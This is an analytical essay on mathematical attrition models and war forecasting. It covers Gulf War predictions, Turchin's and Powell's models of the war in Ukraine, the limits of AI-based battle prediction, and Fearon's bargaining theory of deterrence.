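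Mearsheimer's forecast was the closest, and he did not use an attrition model. He correctly judged that the Iraqi troops were much worse than the coalition's. But his success is weak evidence that judgement beats calculation, since "fewer than 1,000 killed" is a wide range and one of several forecasters will usually be nearly right. Aaron Anderson, a US Army major, draws almost the opposite lesson in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. He compares Dupuy with planners at the US Third Army, who worked from Army doctrine, and finds Dupuy far more accurate. Dupuy's model also did better than a head count would have, because by his own figures the Iraqis had the larger army.

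### Kyiv in 2022

In early February 2022, Mark Milley, then the most senior American general, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. Many Western analysts also expected a quick Russian victory. Russian troops reached the outskirts of the city but withdrew by early April. *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine* (Hamel, 2026) describes how Russia failed to remove Ukraine's leadership and then turned to a strategy of exhausting the country.

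The forecast seems to have rested on expert judgement rather than an attrition model, so its failure is weak evidence about the equations. But as in 1991, forecasters overrated a heavily equipped army because they could count its equipment more easily than they could judge how well the army would use it. The overrated army was the defender in 1991 and the attacker in 2022.

### Turchin's pre-registered model

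Once the front in Ukraine had settled, the war looked better suited to attrition models. Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, pre-registered a test of one in *Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model* (2023). He published his equations and his method of judging them before the outcome was known.

Turchin wanted to compare two arguments from January 2023. The economist Paul Krugman thought economic power favoured Ukraine, because the combined economy of the United States and the European Union was about twenty times the size of Russia's. Scott Ritter, a former American intelligence officer, thought Russia would win because Ukraine was losing men and equipment faster than it could replace them. Turchin added a third possibility, that unforeseen events decide wars and make all such calculations useless.

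His model uses four equations for each side:

dP/dt = a(1 − P/S)

dQ/dt = bP − gQ

enemy deaths per day = d × gQ

dN/dt = h(1 − (N + C)/M) − own deaths per day.

P is the production of weapons and ammunition, which grows until it reaches a limit, S, set by the size of the economy. Q is the stock of weapons and ammunition. Production adds to it, and firing uses up a share, g, each day. Each shell fired kills d enemy soldiers on average. N is the size of the army, C is its total deaths so far, and M is the number of people it can recruit from. Recruitment slows as this pool empties. Losses in this model depend on how much the enemy fires, which suits a war of artillery or drones better than Lanchester's equations, where losses depend on the number of enemy soldiers.

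Turchin illustrated the model with rough figures. He assumed that Ukraine fired 5,000 shells a day and Russia 20,000. Journalists had estimated about 75,000 Russian military deaths in the first 15 months, or 450 days, which gives

d = 75,000 / (5,000 × 450) = 1/30,

or one death for every 30 Ukrainian shells. He then used the same value for Russian shells. At 20,000 shells a day, that means about 667 Ukrainian deaths a day, four times the Russian number.

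In the model, the war ends when one side's deaths reach a certain share of its population. To find that share, Turchin looked at nine countries in wars that lasted more than two years. Five were defeated, and four fought to a stalemate. Their battle deaths ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 per cent of the population, with a median of 2.65 per cent. For the 28 million people in the parts of Ukraine that Russia did not control, the median comes to 741,000 deaths. Because the estimate is so uncertain, he used a range of 500,000 to a million. The equivalent range for Russia was three to four million.

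With these inputs, Ukraine reaches its limit long before Russia. To reverse the result, Turchin had to assume that Russian shell production fell by four-fifths and that Western production grew twice as fast as in the main version.

The threshold is a weak part of the model because the sample contains no winners. The Soviet Union lost more than 4 per cent of its population as military dead in the Second World War and won. A country's tolerance for losses may depend on what it expects to happen if it gives up, and population figures do not measure that.

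### Krawczyk's objection

In *Peter Turchin's attrition war model*, Paweł Krawczyk says he thinks the model went wrong because Turchin assumed that both sides killed the same number of people per shell. He points out that this assumption almost guarantees victory for the side with more shells. The model predicted about 400,000 Ukrainian and 150,000 Russian deaths after three years, while most independent estimates put Russian losses higher. When Krawczyk reran it with 0.06 deaths per Ukrainian shell and 0.006 per Russian shell, it gave about 120,000 Ukrainian and 250,000 Russian deaths, close to the estimates available in 2025.

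Krawczyk also fitted his version, choosing the two values to match the known losses. But it shows that the exchange ratio in Turchin's illustration came from an assumption rather than from data on Ukrainian losses.

The correction changes the predicted date of defeat but not the predicted loser. At a rate of 120,000 deaths every three years, Ukraine would take more than 12 years to reach its limit of 500,000. Russia, at 250,000 every three years, would take 36 years to reach its limit of three million. Ukraine would still reach its limit first because that limit is much lower, but few people expect the war to last that long. By the CSIS estimate, Ukraine's deaths up to December 2025 were 10 to 28 per cent of its limit.

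In *War in Ukraine VII*, Turchin checked his forecast in August 2025 and wrote that Ukraine had entered the zone where its army could collapse at any moment. He based this on where the date fell on his simulated curves, not on a count of Ukrainian dead, which independent estimates put far below 500,000. He accepted that he had been wrong to treat artillery as the main cause of death, since drones had replaced it. He also said that, based on the model, it would be surprising if Ukraine were still fighting after February 2027.

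That date gives a useful check, but the formal test can't be done until the war ends. Turchin will then estimate the inputs from better records and measure the outcome by the share of Ukraine's territory that Russia holds. If he again calculates d from the number of deaths, the model's death total will match the records almost automatically. The harder part of the test will be whether the losing side gave up when its deaths reached the predicted share of its population. He has already declared that the economic hypothesis will fail no matter when the war ends, which is premature by his own rules.

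### Powell's model, step by step

*Estimating Trajectories in Attritional Warfare* (Powell, 2026) made a more exact forecast in February 2026, estimating when the Ukrainian army would begin to collapse. Warwick Powell is an adjunct professor in Queensland who usually writes about China and supply chains.

Powell first converted each army into "lethal units", counting a soldier as 1, an armoured vehicle as 10 and a shell as 0.01. He estimated that Ukraine had 550,000 units in November 2025 and 450,000 to 500,000 in February, and that Russia had 680,000 to 700,000. MacKay's warning about adding soldiers and vehicles on a single scale applies here too.

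He then calculated Ukraine's strength one day at a time:

U tomorrow = U today + r − βR.

U and R are the Ukrainian and Russian forces, r is Ukraine's daily replenishment, and α and β are the attrition coefficients for Ukrainian and Russian fire. Powell put α between 0.0018 and 0.0020 and β between 0.0012 and 0.0025.

The calculation repeats until Ukraine falls to 73 per cent of its November strength, about 400,000 units. Powell assumed that below this level the army would be too thin to hold a continuous front. He therefore multiplied its losses by 2.5 from that point until it reached half its original strength, which he treated as collapse. He expected Ukraine to reach the 73 per cent threshold between May and August 2026 and to be exhausted three to four months later. He also expected Russian advances to speed up from at most one kilometre a day to between 5 and 10.

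Powell based the threshold on earlier fighting, such as the Russian encirclement of Pokrovsk, and admitted that it varies with terrain. But his model places a sharp break at one value. Without that break, the Ukrainian army in the model would keep shrinking at its old rate instead of collapsing.

### How sensitive the date is

The table gives the time Ukraine would take to fall from 500,000 units to 400,000, if Russia keeps 690,000 units throughout.

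| Assumption | Net loss per day | Days to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.0025, no net replenishment | 1,725 | 58 |
| β = 0.0012, no net replenishment | 828 | 121 |
| β = 0.0012, 5,000 recruits a month | 661 | 151 |
| β = 0.0012, 10,000 recruits a month | 495 | 202 |

Varying β alone across Powell's range moves the date by two months. If Ukraine starts with 450,000 units, the lower of his estimates for February, the times in the first two rows halve.

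The rows that include recruits matter because Powell seems to have counted Ukrainian losses twice. He reports that Ukraine recruits 5,000 to 10,000 people a month but sets its replenishment at roughly zero, reasoning that losses cancel out the recruits. His equation then subtracts the losses again. For Russia, he enters a gain of 700 to 900 units a day, close to its full recruitment. Counting Ukraine's recruits the same way delays the threshold by one to nearly three months at the lower value of β.

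His figures are also inconsistent. In one passage he puts Ukraine's net loss at between 100 and 900 units a day, which means it would reach the threshold in anywhere from four months to almost three years. He says the final collapse would take three to four months, but under the formula, with losses multiplied by 2.5, Ukraine would fall from 400,000 units to 275,000 in 29 to 60 days.

Powell's range for β may be far too high. *Russia Loses More Than 50,000 Troops in September* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) reports that a NATO official told Bloomberg Ukraine had about 5,000 casualties in September 2026. With 690,000 Russian units, that is 0.00024 casualties per unit per day, a fifth of Powell's lowest value, and his lower recruitment figure would be enough to replace them all. The official was anonymous and had reason to favour Ukraine. But *Russia suffers record troop losses in October* (Powers,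 2026) cites an earlier CSIS estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 Ukrainian casualties by the end of 2025, which averages 360 to 430 a day and gives a β of about half Powell's lowest value.

Vehicle losses do not make up the difference. Powell assumed that Ukraine lost 20 to 50 tanks, other armoured vehicles and guns a day, worth 200 to 500 units. Oryx recorded 411 Ukrainian armoured vehicles lost between early January and early June 2026, fewer than three a day. Its count omits guns and unphotographed losses, but these would have to be most of the total for Powell's figure to be right.

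### The forecast moves

In May 2026 Powell put the tipping point between July and September. Powell (2026) called this the original window in *The attritional war in Ukraine*, but in his February article he had given May to August.

He now estimated that Ukraine had 320,000 to 380,000 units left, or 58 to 69 per cent of its November strength. By his own rule, Ukraine had already passed the threshold and its losses should have more than doubled, but he described slow, local Russian progress. He lowered the threshold to a range of 65 to 73 per cent and said the collapse would come as a series of local failures rather than along the whole front.

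By his May figures, even without the multiplier, Ukraine would have lost 900 to 1,700 units a day and fallen to half its November strength by about 9 September at the latest.

Powell supported his high value of β partly with exchanges of the dead, in which there were often 25 to 35 Ukrainian bodies for every Russian one. But an army can recover bodies only from ground it can reach. While the Russians were advancing, they would have collected many of the Ukrainian dead as well as their own, so the ratio depends on who held the ground as well as on how many men each side lost.

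*Formula developed by long-dead British polymath shows one side nearing defeat*, a popular account of the model by multipolaritypod, said that another analyst had replicated the results and that Turchin's model pointed the same way. Replication shows that Powell's arithmetic can be repeated, but it does not show whether the inputs are right. Turchin's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both men assumed that Russia inflicts losses on Ukraine faster than Ukraine can bear them.

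Both also warned against trusting the date. Powell called his work estimation rather than prediction, because the model holds its coefficients constant and leaves out morale, weather and sudden changes in drone warfare. In *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?*, Turchin compared Ukraine to a steam engine with a broken valve, where pressure is rising but nobody can tell when the boiler will burst. He doubted whether the 73 per cent threshold still applied, since an army with plenty of drones might hold its positions with fewer men. Powell replied that the tipping point might come in September or January, or a bit after.

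Turchin's comparison is fair if the pressure is rising. In an attrition model, pressure rises when an army loses more than it replaces, and people disagree about whether that is happening. A forecaster who is sure of the direction but vague about the date can also keep blaming missed dates on timing when the direction was wrong.

### What had happened by December 2026

The Ukrainian front did not collapse between May and September. In August, Ukrainian troops were on the offensive near Lyman (ISW, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026*, 2026). In October, Russia lost more ground than it gained for a second month, and ISW then judged that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theatre (Cole, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, 2026). Russia made a small net gain in November by ISW's count, but ISW judged that it achieved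 none of its major objectives that month (Smart and Pfarrer, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, 2026).

The event Powell forecast therefore did not happen in the period he gave. His later remark about January and Turchin's date of February 2027 can't be checked yet. The real size of Ukraine's army is secret, so it is impossible to say whether it ever fell to 73 per cent of its former strength. If it did, the predicted sudden acceleration did not follow.

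The coefficient for Ukrainian fire also changed. Ukraine claimed 54,400 Russian casualties in October, or about 1,755 a day. Dividing this by the 500,000 Ukrainian units in Powell's February estimate gives a coefficient of 0.0035 a day, nearly twice the 0.0018 to 0.0020 he assumed. His smaller May estimate of the Ukrainian army would give about 0.005. Even if Ukraine overstated the losses by a third, the October coefficient would be well above his range.

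### The same losses read the other way

Powell expected Ukraine to run out of soldiers, but Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin argued in RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (July 2026) that Ukraine was winning by killing Russian soldiers faster and damaging Russia's economy with long-range drones. Ukraine's war plan aimed for at least 50,000 Russian casualties a month and 200 Russian deaths for every square kilometre Russia took. Gentile and Radin compared Russia's position to Germany's in 1918, when the German army collapsed after four years of attrition.

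Gentile and Radin gave no date and made their forecast conditional on Ukraine keeping up the losses, the strikes on Russia and the support of its allies. They also admitted a serious difficulty, which is that Russia faced little effective opposition at home even though more than 300 of its soldiers were being killed every day, nearly as many as the Americans lost in a week during the Tet Offensive in Vietnam in 1968. Their argument doesn't identify a breaking point, and the breaking point is also the weakest part of Turchin's and Powell's models.

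*Has the Russian-Ukraine War Reached a Turning Point Favoring Ukraine?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, found no decisive shift towards Ukraine as of late June. Russia's gains had slowed from 2,164 square kilometres in the second half of 2025 to 734 in the first half of 2026, according to the Ukrainian mapping group DeepState. DeepState still showed Russia gaining ground every month, whereas maps from the Institute for the Study of War showed a net Russian loss of territory from March to May.

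The article also pointed out that experts had been saying since the first year of the war that Russia could not replace its losses. Two US National Guard officers wrote in 2025 that Russia was recruiting 30,000 soldiers a month and that its army was growing. Supporters of Ukraine have therefore made the same kind of failed forecast as Powell, but about Russia.

Events that autumn fit Gentile and Radin's reading better than Powell's, since Russian casualties rose and the advance stopped. But they do not show that Russia will run out of soldiers. Casualty figures include wounded men who later return to duty, so an army can report more casualties than recruits for months without shrinking. A forecaster needs the number of permanent losses, which neither government publishes.

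### Which inputs failed

The forecasts failed most often because they misjudged the relative effectiveness of the two sides, and seldom mainly because of their arithmetic. Dupuy rated the Iraqis too highly. Turchin assumed equal deaths per shell, whereas Krawczyk needed a tenfold difference to match the estimates of losses. Powell's α was too low by nearly half if Ukraine's October figure is right, and his β was probably at least double the correct value. These are attrition coefficients, or stand-ins for them, which no forecaster could look up before the fighting.

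Replenishment mattered more in the long war in Ukraine than in the short Gulf War of 1991. The Iraqi army received few significant reinforcements in 1991, and its size changed mainly through desertion. In Ukraine, whether an army shrinks depends on the daily difference between recruits and losses, and how Powell accounts for that difference could move his forecast date by months.

The models' breaking points were wrong in both directions. Iraqi troops gave up much earlier than assumed, while Ukraine kept fighting after it had, by Powell's estimate, passed the level at which its front should have given way.

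Forecasts about a single offensive are easier to check than forecasts about a whole war. In December 2026, the analyst Jomini of the West estimated an 80 to 95 per cent chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had culminated, meaning that the attackers no longer had the strength to continue it. The analyst had published four conditions that would have lowered this estimate, found that none had occurred, and reported that a separate judgement from October had failed its test. This kind of forecast does not require estimating a country's breaking point, but it covers only a few weeks and does not predict who will win the war.

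## Whether AI makes battle outcomes more calculable

Powell and Turchin had to guess their attrition coefficients, and in 1990 Dupuy had to guess how well Iraqi troops would fight. Artificial intelligence could replace some of this guesswork with measurement, because armies that use it record far more of the fighting and can analyse the records within hours. These measurements help most with predicting the success rate of a drone strike, less with predicting the winner of a battle, and least with predicting the end of a war.

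### Measuring strikes as they happen

Suppose one drone attack in five succeeds. An analyst can estimate the success rate to within about 8 percentage points from 100 recorded attacks, and to within about 2.5 from 1,000. Drones cause about 1,000 Russian casualties a day, so an analyst could measure the success rate quite precisely from a single day's attacks if Ukrainian crews recorded their misses as carefully as their hits. The historians of Kursk had only 14 daily totals for each army.

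Machines may also behave more consistently than people. Guidance software tracks a target in the same way on every flight, while a pilot's results depend on skill and fatigue. Machines also don't desert or surrender, as many Iraqi soldiers did in 1991. *Ukraine’s Drone War*, a report by Kasapoğlu for the Hudson Institute in Washington, says that Ukrainian units reportedly took a Russian position in April 2026 using only aerial and ground drones. If both sides fought like this, a battle could continue until one side ran out of machines, as Lanchester's equations assume, although a commander could still call it off before then.

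A third advantage is that a computer can run a simulated battle thousands of times to show how much the result depends on luck. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the random error in the average, but it doesn't correct errors in the inputs. In the missile battle between two groups of 10, for example, a 20 per cent error in the figure for the defences raised the loss from 5 units to 8.

### Coefficients that go out of date

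Russian troops keep adding cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles. Kasapoğlu reports that Ukrainian recognition software trained on older pictures becomes less accurate as a result, so its developers have to keep supplying new ones.

He thinks more complex, non-linear methods will almost certainly replace Lanchester's laws, because a drone's combat value keeps changing. This doesn't quite follow, since a coefficient that changes without warning is a problem for any method, and a more complex model usually has more coefficients to estimate.

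New software can change a coefficient much faster than new weapons or better training could. Suppose one side makes 1,000 drone attacks a day and 200 succeed, until the enemy switches on a new jammer and only 100 do. A forecaster who uses the average of the last 30 days will still predict about 197 successes after the first bad day, and about 150 after two weeks. One who looks only at the latest day will notice the change at once, because luck alone would almost never cause such a large fall. Better records therefore help forecasters discover sooner that a coefficient has changed, but don't help them predict the change.

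An enemy can exploit this by keeping a new jammer or new software switched off until the main attack. No amount of data from the July 2020 skirmish could have prepared the Armenians for the TB2. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, add that an enemy may "poison" the data that an AI system learns from. An army could leave decoys in the open for a month so that its opponent's software learns to look for the wrong thing.

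### When a whole fleet fails at once

In large battles, good and bad luck tend to average out, as Armstrong's salvo model showed, unless one cause affects many weapons together. Drones that run the same software have such a cause built in. If N drones each succeed with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two of them, the variance of the share that succeeds is

p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

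When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks as the fleet grows. With 1,000 drones and an even chance of success for each, the number of successes will almost always be between about 470 and 530. If ρ is only 0.05, the range widens to roughly 280 to 720. A fleet of 10,000 would have almost the same percentage range, because the variance can't fall below p(1 − p)ρ however large the fleet. The success rate of 1,000 drones with this correlation is about as hard to predict as that of 20 independent drones.

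In the extreme case, a flaw disables the whole fleet. If there is a one in ten chance that the enemy has found such a flaw, the fleet will score about 500 successes nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. The average is 450, a result that will almost never occur. Analysts can't estimate the chance of such a failure from past attacks, because the flaw doesn't show up in the records until someone uses it.

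An army can reduce the risk of losing its whole fleet by using different designs. If it divides the fleet among four designs, each with an independent one in ten chance of failure, the chance that all four fail falls to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about a third.

Ukraine uses hundreds of types of drone, which protects it against a flaw in any one of them. But Kasapoğlu describes dependencies that many types share. Nearly all contain Chinese materials or components. Ukraine's DELTA system relies on cloud computing, and on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, disrupting banks and businesses across the region. Russia reportedly feeds false satellite-navigation signals to long-range Ukrainian drones, sending them off course into NATO countries. Each case shows how one cause can affect many weapons, though none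 is the failure of a whole autonomous fleet.

Autonomy changes what can make many drones fail at once. A drone that steers itself no longer depends on a radio link, but it uses the same recognition software as every other drone of its kind. Because these drones all aim the same way, the outcome of a strike is easier to calculate while the software works, but they may all miss together when it fails.

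### Battles in closed worlds

Attrition models predict winners well when nobody can change the rates at which units do damage. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) tested several, including a version of Lanchester's square law, on 6,066 fights from the computer game *StarCraft*. The models predicted winners more accurately than SparCraft, a more detailed simulator of the same game. They usually did best with the damage rates set in advance, but remained very accurate when the program estimated the rates from recorded games. Players can't change these rates during a match, so rates from earlier fights still apply in later ones.

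Software can also usually predict the winner of a simulated air battle early in the fight. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, studied fights between two pairs of aircraft flown by autonomous programs. They gave four machine-learning methods 53 facts about each fight, such as the distance between the aircraft, their speed and their remaining missiles. After one minute, one method predicted the winner correctly 87.8 per cent of the time. Over whole fights, the best method was right 91.7 per cent of the time.

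These scores are impressive, but the predictions were made during the fight. If one side has already fired its missiles and missed, the program's inputs partly reveal the result. The programs flying the aircraft also came from the same research project as the training data. An air force would face enemy software that it had never seen and that might change within a week.

### Learning from recorded battles

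Learning programs have far less data on real battles. In *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees*, Coban (2001) used 658 battles from an updated version of the HERO data. A classification tree sorts battles by a series of questions, such as whether the attacker had more tanks, and predicts the most common result in each final group. Coban built the trees from earlier battles and tested them on later ones, a harder test than most attrition models have faced. The table gives the percentage of winners predicted correctly.

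| Years used to build the tree | Years tested | Battles tested | Always picking the attacker | Tree with numbers, weapons and tactics | Tree with ratings of leadership, morale etc. added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1799 | 1799–1847 | 55 | 55% | 45% | 80% |
| 1805–1915 | 1916–1918 | 82 | 68% | 43% | 76% |
| 1920–1944 | 1944–1945 | 71 | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| 1940–1948 | 1950–1982 | 73 | 70% | 71% | 66% |
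| 1600–1944 | 1940–1982 | 223 | 67% | 58% | 74% |

Across the first four tests combined, the trees without ratings were right about 56 per cent of the time, less often than the 64 per cent that always picking the attacker would have achieved. The programs had found patterns in the older battles that did not hold in the newer ones.

Adding the ratings raised the figure to about 73 per cent, but historians had made them with hindsight. Attackers they rated as having better leadership won 92 per cent of their battles.

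Coban also built 533 trees in sequence, each from 125 consecutive battles, and used each tree to predict the next battle. The most useful predictor changed over time, from leadership in the early battles to initiative in the First World War and then to tanks and air support. Trees built from earlier battles failed to predict those of the Second World War, when armies introduced new weapons and tactics. A program trained on wars before 2022 would probably have the same trouble predicting battles fought with drones.

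Machine-learning methods have improved greatly since 2001, and they can extract more from old data than a simple formula can. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) examines disputes in which states threatened, displayed or used force. The standard measure, which compares the two countries' material resources, predicted how the disputes ended barely better than guessing. The paper's own score, trained on the same underlying data, improved on guessing by about ten times as much. This is good evidence that analysts had been using the data badly. But ten times a very small improvement may still be modest, and many such disputes never lead to a battle.

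Historical tests of a language model's battle predictions are almost worthless because its training data includes accounts of the battles. *BattleAgent* (2024) used three models from OpenAI and Anthropic to re-enact Crécy, Poitiers, Agincourt and Falkirk. At Crécy and Agincourt, all three produced heavier French than English losses, as in the historical record. Any history of the Hundred Years' War describes these English victories, so a model could have reproduced the right result from its training data. Much stronger models exist now, but they were trained on the same histories. A fair test would record a model's forecasts before the battles were fought.

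### Software that plans a battle

Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) at the Swedish Defence Research Agency built a tool that searches for the best way to deploy a mechanised battalion. In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, they tried it on an imagined invasion of Rådmansö, a peninsula north-east of Stockholm, and marked 14 places where fighting might occur. Ten platoons can be distributed among these places in about 289 billion ways, far too many for a staff to consider.

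The program begins by simulating 256 deployments spread evenly across the possibilities. It then makes new deployments by moving one platoon or combining two good deployments, and drops those with the worst results. This way it simulates only about 4,500 deployments. After each battle the defenders win, it tries up to 40 new moves for every surviving platoon.

This is an improvement in planning, but it predicts losses in an old-fashioned way. Each platoon has a combat value, and tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth give the losses for each ratio of values. A unit is out of action when it falls below 30 per cent of its original value. The simulation leaves out terrain and weather. The attackers follow fixed routes, taken from a 2003 demonstration, no matter how the defenders deploy. The tool therefore finds a good deployment against an enemy who never reacts, and its estimate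 of the result can be no more accurate than the tables.

Searching through thousands of plans can even make the forecast worse. Suppose that 4,500 plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are random and independent. The highest score will be too high by about 3.6 times the typical error, because the program picks the plan whose score was raised most by error. The real figure would differ for Schubert and colleagues' tool, where the errors are not independent because all the plans use the same tables, but a commander should still expect the chosen plan to do worse than its score.

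### Forecasting equipment losses in Ukraine

In *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models* (2025), Jonathan Teagan tried five statistical and learning methods on Russian equipment losses that the volunteer project WarSpotting had confirmed from photographs and videos between February 2022 and early July 2025. He then forecast losses for the rest of 2025.

All of the methods extend patterns in past losses, and none includes the size of the Ukrainian army or its supply of drones. ARIMA uses recent values and forecast errors, while Prophet uses a trend and repeating seasonal cycles. LSTM and TCN are neural networks designed for sequences, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

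| Method | Quantity | Forecast for late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Tanks per month | 80–100 in one passage, 63–65 in another |
| TCN | Tanks per month | Slightly over 100 |
| XGBoost | Tanks per day | 3–5 in one passage, 4–8 in another |
| LSTM | All equipment per day | About 10 |
| Prophet | All equipment per day | 15–20, falling slowly |

Eight tanks a day would be about 243 a month, nearly four times the lowest ARIMA figure. Teagan writes that all the models agree on stable or declining losses, but XGBoost predicted a modest rise. Agreement on a flat trend is not very informative when the methods disagree so much about the level of losses. He also doesn't report how accurately the models predicted months held back from training, so readers can't tell which method to prefer.

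The forecasts were much smoother than the recorded losses. Teagan acknowledges that LSTM missed short peaks and lagged behind sudden changes, and that TCN might miss an escalation. The methods also partly learned how people report losses. LSTM picked up a lull at weekends and a surge on Mondays, when volunteers upload their pictures. Teagan left out June 2025 because the reports seemed incomplete. That was reasonable, but Teagan had to decide by hand that the fall in reported losses was not a fall in actual losses, which is the kind of change a forecast should detect.

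WarSpotting may confirm a loss weeks after it happened, which complicates checking such forecasts against later counts. The total for a given month keeps growing, so a forecast that looks too high in January may look right by summer. Even so, ARIMA's forecast of 63 tanks a month and XGBoost's forecast of 243 cannot both be right.

Even a correct forecast of tank losses would not have shown how the war was going. By autumn 2026 Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, while its casualties, by Ukraine's count, had roughly doubled in a year. Steady or falling vehicle losses would therefore not have meant that the fighting had eased. Teagan acknowledges that the data show how many vehicles Russia lost but not how many it had left.

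### What forecasting contests show

AI has a better record in general forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest between teams of programs, or bots, and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

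The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots did 12 points worse than the professionals, and individual professionals took the top four places. But AI models have probably also caught up with the best human forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

An AI that matches human experts may still predict wars badly, because the experts may too. As Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a high percentage of correct answers shows nothing by itself, because the questions may be easy, so contests compare forecasters with one another. Human experts expected Kyiv to fall within days in 2022, and an AI that matched them would have been just as wrong.

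The questions also differ from those in an attrition model. One in early 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Tesla has no reason to change its deliveries to defeat the forecasters, whereas an army gains by doing what its enemy thinks unlikely. Another contest, the Metaculus Cup, includes questions closer to war, such as whether the United States will attack Iran, but that question is about a government's decision to fight rather than the result of the fighting.

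Still, the bots have one clear advantage over the equations because they can use any information, including news about recruitment, elections and arms deliveries. They could also answer hundreds of short-term questions about a war, such as whether Russia will gain more than 100 square kilometres next month. Scoring those answers would show whether events that a bot gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Each war ends only once, so a good record on monthly questions would be indirect evidence that a bot can forecast how the war will end.

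### Cheaper prediction, dearer judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that better prediction will make war more predictable. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgement means deciding how much each possible result is worth. They argue that as prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, because they are used together with prediction.

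An AI system might estimate, for example, that an attacking force has a 70 per cent chance of taking a town and would suffer 5,000 casualties. Someone still has to decide whether the town is worth those losses, which depends on politics as well as tactics.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Automation is risky where the goal is clear but data are scarce, and a weapon may strike the wrong people. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines need to work together. Strategy and command also require difficult judgements and usually lack good data, and they think people keep the advantage there. Because the data and judgement needed may be missing in war, they expect "significant uncertainty" in conflicts fought with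 AI.

Some of this has dated, because most military AI in 2020 recognised patterns, whereas current models can write and criticise plans. The line between machine prediction and human judgement has become less clear. Their argument about the enemy doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. If AI becomes good at solving a military problem, they write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The adversary may attack the other side's alliances or public support instead of its troops, and the war may drag on without a clear result. The war in Ukraine fits this description, since strikes are recorded in detail and the front is almost static, although it might have lasted as long for other reasons.

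Armies tried to calculate the outcomes of battles long before they had AI. Soviet staffs calculated what they called the correlation of forces and means. They gave each type of weapon a coefficient, added up the total for each side and checked whether the ratio was high enough where they planned to break through. The method could help a staff decide where to send more artillery, but it had the usual problems of putting unlike weapons on one scale and taking coefficients from earlier wars.

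The American defence secretary Robert McNamara used body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats this as a warning against reducing war to mathematical estimates. Ukraine's count of Russian casualties is far better documented than those body counts. But analysts could not tell from even a perfect count how many losses the Russian government will accept.

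Chinese military writers call the next stage of warfare "intelligentized", meaning that AI helps gather information, plan operations and control weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its planners have to train and test such systems mostly on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. Goldfarb and Lindsay question whether China's armed forces have the technical skill, flexibility and operational experience to use AI well. Chinese planners could measure their own weapons accurately in exercises, but they would have to guess how a real enemy would respond.

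## What calculable outcomes would do to deterrence

If two governments could calculate a war's outcome in advance, they would seem to have little reason to fight it. The expected loser could give way, the expected winner could settle for slightly less than it would have won, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in 1973 that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If he was right, an attrition model that both sides trusted would prevent many wars.

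Agreement about the likely winner removes one cause of war. But two governments that agree may still fight if attacking first would bring a large advantage, or if one of them expects to grow weaker. Where agreement keeps the peace, it may do so only because the weaker side gives in.

### The bargaining model

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard model. Two countries, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p, and the war costs A cA and B cB, measured as shares of that total value. On average, A gets p − cA from fighting and B gets 1 − p − cB.

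A does better by accepting any share above p − cA than by fighting, and B does better by letting A have any share below p + cB. The shares in between form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so if the two agree on p and war costs them anything at all, some deal is better for both than war. (The model assumes that neither government likes gambling for its own sake.)

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 in a war, whoever won. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, it demands at least 0.6. If B puts A's chance at 0.4, it concedes at most 0.5, so no deal is acceptable to both. If both put A's chance at 0.55, both prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 to war.

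Differing estimates rule out a deal only when the gap between them is larger than the total cost of the war, here 0.2. If A's true chance is 0.55, each side in the first example was too optimistic by 0.15. Errors of just under 0.1 each would still have left room for a deal. A shared estimate allows a deal even if it is wrong. If A and B both relied on a faulty model that put A's chance at 0.7, they could avoid fighting by agreeing to give A a share between 0.6 and 0.8, though B would give up more than it needed to.

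Fearon gave three reasons why governments might disagree about each side's chance of winning. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, and one side may know something the other doesn't. Better models would help most with disagreements between analysts, and Fearon suspected that these might matter more than secrets about military strength. If secrets were the main problem, a government whose opponent refused to back down should conclude that the opponent was stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis.

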